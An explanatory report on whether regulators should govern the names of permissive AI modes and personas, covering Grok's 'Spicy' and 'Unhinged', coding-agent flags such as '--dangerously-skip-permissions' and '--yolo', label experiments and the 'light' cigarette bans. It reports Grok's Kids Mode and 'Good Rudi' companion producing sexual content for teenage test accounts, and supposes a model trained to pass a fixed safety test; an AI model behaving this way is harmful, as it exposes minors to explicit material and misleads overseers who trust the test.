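# Should regulators control how AI products name their loosened-safety modes and personas?

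## What are loosened-safety modes and personas, and what can their names do?

A permissive mode is a setting in an AI product that relaxes the default limits on content or actions. In a chatbot, those limits mostly concern sex, violence, abuse and risky advice. In a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, they mostly concern which actions need the user's approval. A persona is a named character or role that a user can select to change how the AI system talks and behaves. Many personas change only the tone, but those that also relax the limits count as permissive modes.

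Companies choose very different names for these settings. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has offered a voice named "Unhinged" and an image setting named "Spicy" in its chatbot Grok. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting that users turn on by typing "--dangerously-skip-permissions". "Spicy" and "dangerously" are descriptors, words in a product's name or on its label that suggest a quality, such as "light" on a cigarette pack.

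Governments already control some descriptors on cigarettes, food and medicines, so they could in principle control the names of loosened-safety modes and personas too. Such a naming rule would govern what a company may call a product or mode, while a conduct rule governs what the product or mode may do, whatever its name. The case for naming rules depends on whether names change what people expect and do, and on whether a naming rule would achieve anything that a conduct rule would not.

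### How one model comes to have several modes

A company can create several modes from one model by changing what surrounds it, starting with the instructions. These are text that the company places before the user's messages and that users normally never see. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that xAI's website at one point exposed the instructions for several Grok personas. For the conspiracy character, xAI had written "You are a crazy conspiracist", added a habit of watching Infowars videos, and asked for follow-up questions to keep the user engaged. Such a paragraph may be most of the difference between that character and Grok's "Professor".

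Instructions influence a model but do not bind it. Filters are stricter because they are separate software that passes or blocks a request, an answer or an action. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how the checks differ by mode. In Manual mode, the program stops and asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in the user's place. In bypassPermissions mode, which "--dangerously-skip-permissions" turns on, almost every action runs immediately, though a few, such as a recognised command to delete the user's home directory, still bring up a prompt.

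Some companies require users to opt in or accept a warning before they can use a loosened-safety mode. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, noted that "Spicy" appeared in Grok only after a user had turned on "NSFW mode" (not safe for work) in the settings, so users saw a fairly plain label before the playful one. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypassPermissions enabled, and asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. The program closes if they decline, and normally doesn't show the warning again once they accept.

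An age gate is the other common device. *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by the children's media group Common Sense Media (last updated January 2026), describes a weak one. Grok's mobile app asked users for their age but did not verify it. Those who gave an age under 18 got the default chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, a red panda named "Good Rudi". Those who gave an adult birth date got everything, including "Bad Rudi" and the sexual companions. The website did not ask for an age. Testers also found that in long conversations Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices, with explicit content. One would expect this if little more than instructions separated the characters, but there may be another cause. Age can also trigger a stricter mode automatically. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter limits for users whom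 OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17.

Users see almost none of this machinery. What they see is a name, perhaps a warning, and afterwards the output.

### Which names are in use

Developer tools provide the strongest evidence for late 2026 because their makers keep the documentation current. In late November, Anthropic listed six modes for Claude Code: Manual, acceptEdits, plan, auto, dontAsk and bypassPermissions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that removes both the approval step and the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* still listed two official names for this setting, "--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox" and "--yolo" (short for "you only live once").

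Grok's names are harder to date. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* covered the February 2025 launch of voices including "Unhinged", "Storyteller", "Conspiracy", "Unlicensed Therapist" and "Sexy", which had an 18+ label. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* also listed "Romantic", "Meditation", "Grok Doc" and "Professor". Common Sense Media still found conspiracy, unhinged, romantic, sexy and therapist modes in January 2026, along with an argumentative one.

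xAI introduced "Spicy" in the summer of 2025 as one of four video settings in Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The other three were "Custom", "Normal" and "Fun", according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. It is unclear whether xAI still uses the name "Spicy". Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, described the marketing of "spicy mode" in the past tense, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported. ChatGPT's "adult mode", an informal name, had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

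### Describing, promising, warning, joking, softening

These names serve at least five purposes. The table groups the main examples by the purpose that seems most important, though several of the placements are judgment calls.

| Name | Product | What the mode or persona does | Main job of the name | Last documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sexy" | Grok | Sexual role play | Describes | January 2026 |
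| "Conspiracy" | Grok | Talks up conspiracy theories | Describes | January 2026 |
| acceptEdits | Claude Code | Approves file edits and common file commands | Describes | November 2026 |
| "Professor", "Grok Doc" | Grok | Plays an academic or a doctor | Promises | February 2025 |
| "Kids Mode" | Grok | Should limit content for minors | Promises | January 2026 |
| --dangerously-skip-permissions | Claude Code | Runs nearly everything unchecked | Warns | November 2026 |
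| danger-full-access | Codex | Loosest of three sandbox settings | Warns | September 2026 |
| --yolo | Codex | Runs every command without approval or sandbox | Jokes | September 2026 |
| "Unhinged" | Grok | Shouts, swears and insults the user | Jokes | January 2026 |
| "Spicy" | Grok Imagine | Generates nudity | Softens | January 2026, present status unclear |
| auto | Claude Code | Has a second model review actions instead of the user | Softens, arguably | November 2026 |

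A mode's name can be a joke and still describe its behavior accurately. When the AI developer Riley Goodside kept interrupting the "Unhinged" voice and asking it to yell louder, it screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up. Users could expect that kind of behavior from the name. "Unlicensed Therapist" is harder to classify because "therapist" implies a service, while "unlicensed" jokingly disclaims the credentials for it.

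A name's softening effect is easiest to see when someone close to the product describes it more plainly. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that Mati Roy, an xAI employee, wrote in a since-deleted post that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity". The name "spicy" borrows a word for food and leaves out the nudity. Auto mode is a more debatable case. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to "--dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic cautions elsewhere that it "does not guarantee safety". The word "auto" conveys neither the comparison nor the caution, but that may only be for brevity.

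Even names meant only to describe a mode can mislead. In Claude Code, a user who turns on acceptEdits also approves commands that delete files in the working folder, which few people would call an edit. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses every action it would otherwise have asked about, though the name sounds like permission to go ahead without asking. The settings file still uses the value "default" for Manual mode, although ordinary sessions now start in auto mode. That name was accurate when Anthropic chose it and became inaccurate when the product changed. A regulator who approved mode names at launch would see names become inaccurate in the same way, probably often, because these products change so frequently.

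### One mode under four names

An implied claim is one that reasonable people infer from a name without being told it outright. Comparing the names of real products is a poor way to isolate such claims, because the products differ too. It is easier to imagine one mode and change only its name.

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has a mode that writes sexual and graphically violent material, refuses fewer questions about drugs, and omits the messages that direct distressed users to a helpline. The mode uses the same model as the default setting and makes factual errors at the same rate. An adult who encounters this mode for the first time might plausibly expect the following.

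| Name | Content | Accuracy | Risk | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spicy" | Flirtation, swearing, perhaps some nudity | As usual | Embarrassment at most | Hardly arises; it is entertainment |
| "Explicit" | Sex and violence in full | As usual | Offence, or a child seeing it | The user, who asked for it |
| "Creative" | Fiction and unusual style | Lower, since the mode may invent things | None to speak of | The company, as with any ordinary feature |
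| "Reduced safeguards" | Unclear; whatever the default refuses | Possibly lower | Real, but of no stated kind | Open to dispute |

These are conjectures, and an experiment might find that most people ignore the name. If the conjectures are roughly right, "Creative" is the worst of the four because it conceals the sexual material and suggests a change in accuracy that does not exist. "Explicit" describes the content accurately but does not indicate that the helpline messages are gone, which for some users matters more than anything else about the mode. Only "Reduced safeguards" would prepare anyone for that, but a parent could not tell from it whether the mode produces pornography. Both sides could also use that name in a dispute over blame, since the company can argue that the user accepted the risk and the user can argue that the company admitted to removing a protection. No short name seems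 to cover all four columns.

### Hiding a mode and advertising it

A name can mislead people about how permissive a mode is, or it can attract them by describing the mode accurately. Critics of xAI's "Spicy" mode could make either complaint, and the two need different remedies. California's attorney general leaned towards the second. In *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he described a mode that generates explicit content and that xAI had used as a marketing point. Such marketing works only if customers understand the name. Replacing "Spicy" with "Explicit" would help anyone the old name had misled, but it might also advertise the mode more effectively.

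Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that NSFW uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This is strong evidence of demand, but it tells us almost nothing about how much the name itself attracts users, since people who want sexual images would presumably look for them under any label. Some users also expect looser limits than they get. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, published complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The headline comes from one of those complaints.

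The evidence must first establish whether names affect users. The right test keeps the mode the same, varies its name, and measures what people expect and then what they do. Codex comes close to providing such a test because it gives the same setting two names, one a warning and the other a joke. But counting how many people type each name would be misleading, because people who are already cautious may prefer the warning, and because "--yolo" is 6 characters long while the warning is 42.

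Separately, a mild name might lead an agency or legislature to tolerate a mode for longer, or punish it less, than a blunt name would. Real cases rarely isolate the name's effect. The disputes over "Spicy," for example, involve sexual images of real people and of children, which are serious enough to bring in the authorities whatever the mode is called. A naming rule might protect users if names influence them, but if names influence only officials, the simpler remedy is for officials to test the product instead of relying on its name.

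A company can change what an AI product does without changing its name. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that in January 2026, after a global backlash, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. An order to rename "Spicy" would have left all of those images available.

Some rules tie a mode's name to how it behaves, for instance by allowing the name "Kids Mode" only on a mode that blocks sexual content. A company can comply by fixing the mode or renaming it. Common Sense Media's testers, using accounts set up as teenagers', found that Grok with Kids Mode enabled still generated sexualised images and used sexually violent language. Renaming the mode would have removed the false implied claim, but teenagers would still have had the same images.

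## Do names and labels change how people judge and use AI systems?

Names and labels change what people think of an AI system, though usually only a little. There is less evidence that they change what people do with it. No published experiment appears to have varied only the name of a permissive mode. The closest evidence comes from experiments on warning labels and on descriptions of AI systems, and from older research on private browsing, television and video games.

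### A warning label on a flattering chatbot

The most informative recent experiment tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot. Everyone talked for eight turns with the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third was warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

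Participants then rated the chatbot and their own part in the dispute. The table shows the differences from the group without a banner as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread).

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
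| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

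An effect of d = 0.18 means that the warned group's average trust score was 0.18 standard deviations below the control group's. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 57% of the warned group trusted the chatbot less than the average person in the control group did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. At d = 0.11, the figure is 54%. These effects are small, and the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

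Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels shift how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. The evidence for the second part is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about and planned to treat a null result as supported only if the data ruled out an improvement that large. For people's belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for the two flattery warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so an improvement of 0.15 is still possible. The estimated effects on that belief, 0.08 and 0.09, are also not much smaller than the 0.11 estimated for trust in the chatbot's performance. The null result is firmer for the longest warning's effect on people's intention to repair the conflict, where the data rule out an improvement above about 0.09. Overall, the warnings seem to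 have had little influence on how people took the advice, and perhaps none.

All of these outcomes are opinions or intentions, although the paper describes the last two as behavioural. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone, or whether those who said they were less likely to use the chatbot again avoided it.

The banner that identified the chatbot as AI probably had no effect because participants already knew. The same may be true of some mode names. A person who has searched the settings for a way to generate nudity will learn little from a button labelled "Explicit". The flattery warnings did give people new information, and trust fell, but people felt just as understood and validated as they did without the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a warning aimed at deliberate judgment would not affect. They also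 cite earlier research finding that flattery between people can work even on those who recognise it as insincere. They propose improving the model's behaviour, which regulators would address through conduct rules.

### Framing and what users type

A few experiments have recorded both what people wrote to a chatbot and what they thought of it. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 people talk to a chatbot in two sessions about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a "friendly companion" that would. It asked both groups the same main questions, about hobbies in one session and about loneliness and relationships in the other.

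The framing made no overall difference to how comfortable people felt, but the order of the topics mattered. When loneliness came first, people in the Stranger group rated their comfort at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.2 in the Familiar group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (d). When hobbies came first, the Familiar chatbot did better on other measures, including people's desire to continue, which averaged 5.5 after the first session, against 4.4 for the Stranger. The researchers tested many combinations in small groups, so these figures are best treated as leads for further research.

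The only behavioural measure was how much people wrote. The Stranger group averaged 84 words and the Familiar group 71, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 63 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour. The framing also went well beyond a name, since the chatbot made explicit claims about its memory and the Familiar version displayed the previous day's conversation.

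*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on behaviour. In an August 2026 experiment, the researchers asked 520 Americans to discuss a personal decision they were unsure about, such as one about work or a relationship. One group believed they were talking to an AI system and the other believed they were talking to another participant, but every partner was one of three AI models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers then used an AI model to classify whether each message asked the partner for a judgment or a decision, rather than for information or help thinking the matter through.

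People who thought they were talking to an AI system asked for judgments or decisions in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% in the other group. About 65% of them did so at least once, compared with 51% of the other group, an odds ratio of 1.80 (a d of roughly 0.3). This effect on people's behavior is larger than any effect in the warning-label experiment.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in more than the label. The model needed different instructions to pass as a person, so it wrote differently. To limit this problem, the researchers separately analyzed each participant's second message, which came after a single reply from the partner. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though that one reply could still explain some of it. The labels "AI" and "human" also differ much more than two names for a chatbot mode would.

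The same paper analyzes a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used chatbots that behaved differently. Users sought judgments or decisions in 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that consistently affirmed them, 5.5% of messages to one that consistently contradicted them, and 4.4% of messages to a balanced one. So a chatbot's behavior can also affect how people use it. The two experiments used tasks too different to show whether labels or behavior matter more.

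An older experiment suggests that a description can change the AI system's output as well as the user's opinion. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes the experiment, which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 310 people talked with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

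People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more positively and it replied more positively, so the conversations grew warmer over time. Conversations with the supposedly manipulative chatbot grew more negative. The effects were larger with GPT-3, the more capable of the two systems. MIT News gives no effect sizes, so this experiment is hard to compare with the others.

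If mode names work the same way, a company could give one model two names and get different output under each. Someone who opens a voice called "Unhinged" will probably try to provoke it, and is likely to get wilder replies than someone who opens "Professor". This is conjecture, but if it is right, it would be harder to separate the effects of a name from those of the product.

Participants were also less likely to believe the negative description. According to MIT News, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023) reports that the placebo effect of believing an AI system is helping persists even when researchers describe the system negatively. Users may therefore discount an alarming name such as "--dangerously-skip-permissions"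 more than a reassuring one.

### Descriptions of imaginary AI products

Most of the remaining experiments used invented products that participants never tried. This design lets researchers change the words and hold everything else fixed, but they can only measure opinions.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion was autonomous and could, for example, turn itself on at any time. Others read that it was sentient and had moods and emotions, or that it had both capacities or neither. The pooled effect across all outcomes was d = 0.72 for autonomy and d = 0.92 for sentience. By the conversion used above, about 76% of participants who read that Corion was autonomous scored above the average of those who did not.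 For sentience, the figure was about 82%.

Those pooled figures combine very different outcomes. In the first experiment (254 participants), the description of autonomy raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale (d = 3.20), which mostly confirms that people had read the text. The effect was 1.47 on how much of a mind people saw in Corion, 0.44 on the belief that AI systems deserve decent treatment, and 0.28 on the belief that AI is harmful. Support for banning advanced forms of AI did not change detectably. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for such bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and left it unchanged in a third. The effect was strongest on beliefs that the text addressed directly and weaker on more distant attitudes.

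Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found the same fading when they showed 270 Reddit users a Reddit page with an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Seeing three made people think the assistant could do more kinds of things, but did not reliably make them think it was more intelligent. No other main effect remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. By analogy, naming a mode "Spicy" might change what content people expect from it without changing how accurate or safe they think it is.

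In the first three Corion experiments, the text used "autonomy" and "sentience" as explicit labels. In the fourth, with 1,451 participants, Pauketat and colleagues removed the labels but kept the descriptions, and the results were largely the same. Most of the effect seems to have come from the full description rather than the two words themselves, but this is only suggestive because the experiments were run at different times.

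In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read three scenarios about AI that helps with planning, parking or steering. One group read about "trustworthy" AI and the other about "reliable" AI, but the scenarios were otherwise identical. The wording made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable, how confident they would feel using it, or whether they intended to use it. For example, average confidence in driving with it was 3.42 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable".

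Two of the other eight questions showed a difference. People who read "trustworthy" were more likely to agree that the technology would be easy to learn and that it "cares about our well-being". The ease-of-learning result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not survive a standard correction for eight tests. The well-being result would, but the word itself may not have caused it, because these participants had first read a definition of "trustworthy" AI that mentioned caring about ethical norms.

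*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) compared humanlike and plain descriptions of 16 fictional products. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described as if it could think, act or communicate like a person and the other in mechanical terms, and chose which they would trust more. Across two studies, they chose the product with the humanlike description 2,544 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49%), a difference consistent with chance.

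Preferences varied by product. People preferred humanlike descriptions for recommendation systems and personal assistants. For two legal products, they preferred the plain description of "Judy" but the humanlike description of "JurisDecide". Many participants explained their choices by what was at stake. For example, one would trust AI more to move goods than to move people. A description seems to matter less when people have a concrete task to reason about, so a permissive mode's name may matter less to someone who already knows what they want to do with it.

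Mode names could still have larger effects. "Spicy" and "Reduced safeguards" suggest quite different products, while "trustworthy" and "reliable" mean nearly the same thing. People may also see a mode name without knowing anything else about the setting, whereas every participant in these experiments read at least a short description.

### What people infer from "private" browsing

Private browsing is probably the closest familiar counterpart to a permissive mode, since it is also a special setting in an ordinary program, with a short name that has to suggest what changes. When the user closes a private window, the browser deletes that session's history and cookies from the device. This hides the session from later users of the same computer, but it does not hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers. Google calls the mode "Incognito", Microsoft "InPrivate", and several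 other browsers "Private".

In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested what people believe about browsers' private mode. Each of the 460 participants read one of 13 explanations, either a control text or one that a real browser displays when a private window opens. They then answered questions about 20 browsing scenarios. Many thought the mode would block advertisements, viruses or tracking by websites. According to Science News' *Private web browsing doesn't mean no one is watching*, over half wrongly believed Google could not record their searches while they were logged in to a Google account. About a quarter believed the mode hid their device's IP address, a number that can reveal a rough location.

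The wording of some explanations also made people more likely to hold false beliefs about targeted advertising, or about tracking by employers and governments. Opera's explanation had assured users that "your secrets are safe".

Abu-Salma and Livshits (2018) interviewed 25 people for *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* and found that their understanding of the term "private browsing" influenced how they used the mode, which suggests that the name itself affects behaviour. Every participant who used the mode did so while logged in to a personal account, usually with Google, mistakenly believing that their history would disappear when they closed the window. The evidence on behaviour is self-reported.

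*Away From Prying Eyes*, a study based on direct observation of browsing, also reports that people used private mode in only 4% of 167,128 sessions. In those sessions, adult websites made up a larger share of the sites people visited than in normal browsing, and searches on sensitive topics were more common. People therefore rely on private mode for the activities they most want to hide, where a false belief about the mode could harm them most.

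These studies do not isolate the effect of the name. Wu and colleagues varied the explanation but kept the mode's name the same. A proper test would give one group a "private" window and another the same window under a name such as "No local history". People might hold many of the same false beliefs under either name, because they picked them up from friends or advertisements. Still, the word "private" plausibly suggests more privacy than the mode can provide, and IDM's *Private browsing* argues that the myths may be hard to dispel unless the name changes.

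The research also gives some reason to doubt that qualifiers (words added to correct what a name implies) work. Browsers display an explanation every time a private window opens, yet many users still misunderstand the mode. Poor explanations may be the cause, since Abu-Salma and Livshits found that none of the three they studied, from Brave, Firefox and Chrome, communicated the mode's main purpose. A clear explanation might work better, but a company cannot assume that a paragraph below a name will undo what the name suggests.

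### Labels that attract the people they should deter

An accurate label can create a different problem by making a product more tempting. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, Bushman and Stack (1996) tested whether warning labels on violent television programmes put viewers off (the "tainted fruit" theory) or attract them (the "forbidden fruit" theory). The second theory holds that people want what they are told to avoid, partly because they resent limits on their freedom to choose. The results favoured this theory, as warnings made people more interested in watching the violent programmes.

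*Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar effect in children. The researchers gave 310 participants aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented video games, some with an age rating or a symbol for violent content, and had them rate how much they wanted to play each game. Restrictive age ratings and violence symbols made games more attractive to both girls and boys in every age group, including 7- and 8-year-olds.

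The comparison with AI products is fairly direct, since Grok's "Sexy" voice carried an 18+ label. Renaming "Spicy" to "Explicit, 18+" could likewise make that mode more appealing to a 14-year-old. Describing the content without mentioning age might not avoid the problem, because the violence symbol also made the games more appealing.

However, these ratings measure how much participants said they wanted to play invented games. In real life, a parent, a price or an age check may stop them from getting a game. A tempting label matters much less behind an effective age gate than behind a weak one like Grok's. The forbidden fruit studies are therefore a better argument for effective age checks than for vague names.

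### The experiment that is missing

The closest experiment on AI personas varied their instructions, and so their behaviour, rather than their names. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a trial on Agnes AI, a commercial chatbot service, in December 2025. The company randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a warm, expressive persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. A test of names would have to change the name and keep the behaviour the same. The trial does show that a company can run a randomised persona experiment on thousands of real users.

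The missing trial would offer one permissive mode under several names. The control group would see a neutral name such as "Mode B", and four other groups would see "Spicy", "Explicit", "Creative" or "Reduced safeguards". A sixth group would see "Spicy" with one plain sentence about what the mode does, to test whether the explanation corrects the impression the name gives. The model, its instructions and its filters must be identical in every group. The name should appear only on the user's screen, because including "Spicy" in the model's instructions could change how it responds.

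Participants would be adults who had agreed in advance to see a broad range of content. The consent form would have to be the same for everyone and fairly general, because a detailed one would tell them what the name was supposed to convey. For that reason and for ethical ones, the mode should probably go no further than swearing, dark humour, mild sexual content and franker answers about drugs.

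The trial would first show participants a settings screen with the default and permissive modes, and record who turns on the permissive mode. Everyone would then complete the same tasks in the permissive mode, whatever they had chosen. Otherwise, differences between the people each name attracts could be mistaken for effects of the name.

For opinions, the researchers would ask what content people expect, how accurate they think the answers are, what could go wrong and who would be responsible. Half of each group would answer before using the mode and half only afterwards, in case the questions themselves change how people behave. The behavioural outcomes would carry more weight:

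- whether people switch the mode on;
- what they ask for in their first message, before the model has said anything that could influence them;
- whether they accept a harmless false answer that the researchers have planted in a paid quiz, or check it against a source;
- whether they return to the default when the software offers it.

The first message people write after seeing a mode's name, and before any reply, is especially useful for measuring the name's effect because the AI's replies can't have influenced it. In the experiment with partners labelled AI or human, most people sent an opening message they had written before they knew who the partner was, so every later message could reflect the partner's replies as well as the label.

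The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison between two groups, the approximate number needed in each is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where z₁ reflects how strict the test is and z₂ reflects the desired chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. For d = 0.15, the formula gives about 700 people per group, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. A trial with six groups and five planned comparisons should use a stricter threshold of 1%, which raises z₁ to 2.58 and the requirement to about 1,040 per group. That makes roughly 6,200 people in total, or about 6,900 if one in ten drops out. If 20% of the control group switched the mode on, a trial of this size could detect a change of about 6 percentage points.

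A smaller trial with coding agents would avoid most of the ethical difficulty. Developers would work on a practice project with disposable files, where a button would let the agent run commands without approval. Depending on the group, the button would say "Yolo", "Dangerous: skip approvals" or, as the neutral control, "Mode B", and pressing it would take the same effort in every group. Researchers could record who presses the button, who makes a backup first, and who stops the agent when it starts to delete something it should keep. Developers are harder to recruit than survey participants, so this trial might aim only for larger effects. To detect a difference of d = 0.3 between each name and the control, it would need about 210 developers per group, or 630 in all.

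Neither trial would provide much evidence about teenagers, because researchers could not ethically place them in an explicit mode. But researchers could ask teenagers to rate descriptions of modes under different names, as Nije Bijvank and colleagues did with games, and check whether an "18+" label makes a chatbot more appealing too.

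## Did banning "light" and "mild" cigarettes change what smokers believed?

The bans on "light" and "mild" cigarettes seem to have had little lasting effect on what smokers in Britain and the United States believed. The bans are still useful evidence about naming rules because manufacturers kept selling nearly the same cigarettes after the words came off the packs, and researchers surveyed smokers for years before and after. Most of the experiments on AI labels lasted minutes or days, and none tested a legal ban.

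### How the words misled

For decades, manufacturers used "light" and "mild" for cigarettes that tasted weaker and produced less tar when smoked by a machine. The main design change was small holes in the filter, which let in fresh air to dilute the smoke in each puff. *Tobacco industry response to a ban on lights descriptors* (Alpert et al., 2017) reports that between 1998 and 2013, filter ventilation was about 27% to 32% for light cigarettes and 50% to 60% for ultralights, compared with 10% to 18% for regular, "full flavour" cigarettes.

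The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. It never covered the ventilation holes or took a bigger puff to make up for diluted smoke. Smokers do both, sometimes without knowing it, because they want a certain dose of nicotine. At 30% ventilation, a 35 ml puff contains about 24.5 ml of undiluted smoke. Someone who takes a 50 ml puff gets 35 ml, as much as the machine would draw from a cigarette with no holes. This arithmetic is simplified (a harder puff also changes how the tobacco burns), but it shows how easily a smoker can cancel out the difference the machine measured.

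In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that light cigarettes were no less harmful than others. By then, many smokers had switched to them to protect their health, and some had done so instead of quitting.

"Light" described the taste accurately, since diluted smoke is cooler and feels milder, but it misled people by implying that milder smoke did less damage. Some advertisements nearly stated this outright. *Ban on Deceptive Cigarette Labels 'Light' and 'Low-Tar' Takes Effect June 22* (Myers, 2010), a statement from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, quotes one for a brand called True: "Considering all I'd heard, I decided to either quit or smoke True."

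### The official test behind the numbers

The Federal Trade Commission unintentionally made the claim more believable. In 1966, it told manufacturers that they could generally state tar and nicotine figures legally if the figures came from this machine test and appeared without health claims. At the time, most public health officials thought less tar meant less lung cancer, so a standard number seemed likely to help smokers choose.

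Companies chose their own descriptors to match ranges of machine readings. The FTC never defined or approved the word "light", and it did not require anyone to print the figures. But advertisements cited the "FTC method", which sounded like an endorsement. In a 2008 brief to the Supreme Court, Philip Morris asserted that the FTC had required the figures and authorised the descriptors. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, replied that the agency had done neither.

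The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to review the test in 1994, proposed changes in 1997, and asked the health department for advice in 1998, but it did not withdraw its guidance until November 2008. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2008) that the figures were "confusing at best" and that its own advice to ignore them had to compete with advertisements that seemed to carry its approval. Of the 36 comments it received, 27 supported withdrawal and 7, including those from the four largest US manufacturers, opposed it. Three of the manufacturers proposed disclosures or disclaimers instead, and one suggested the words "results may vary". The FTC was not convinced that such qualifiers would be enough.

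A regulator could repeat this mistake with AI products. Suppose an agency let a company call a mode "Family" if the model refused nearly all of a fixed list of explicit requests. The company could train the model to pass, much as manufacturers designed cigarettes that did well on the machine. But real conversations are longer and less predictable. Grok's "Good Rudi", for example, became explicit in long conversations, so a test of opening messages could have missed the problem. Parents might trust the name "Family" more than before because the mode had passed a government test.

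### What the bans prohibited

The European Union's ban took effect on 30 September 2003 and covered words such as "low-tar", "light", "ultra-light" and "mild". Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which is broader, countries should prevent packaging from misleading people about health effects by any means, including words, trademarks and images. Australia removed the terms in 2006 and Canada in 2007, according to Cummings, Yong and colleagues (2011). By 2017, 114 countries had bans.

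In the United States, a court acted before Congress did. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a Justice Department racketeering case that the major manufacturers had misled the public about light cigarettes, and ordered them to stop using such descriptors. The companies appealed, and the appeal was still pending when the FTC withdrew its guidance two years later. The FTC cited the pending appeal as its reason for not starting its own case against the descriptors.

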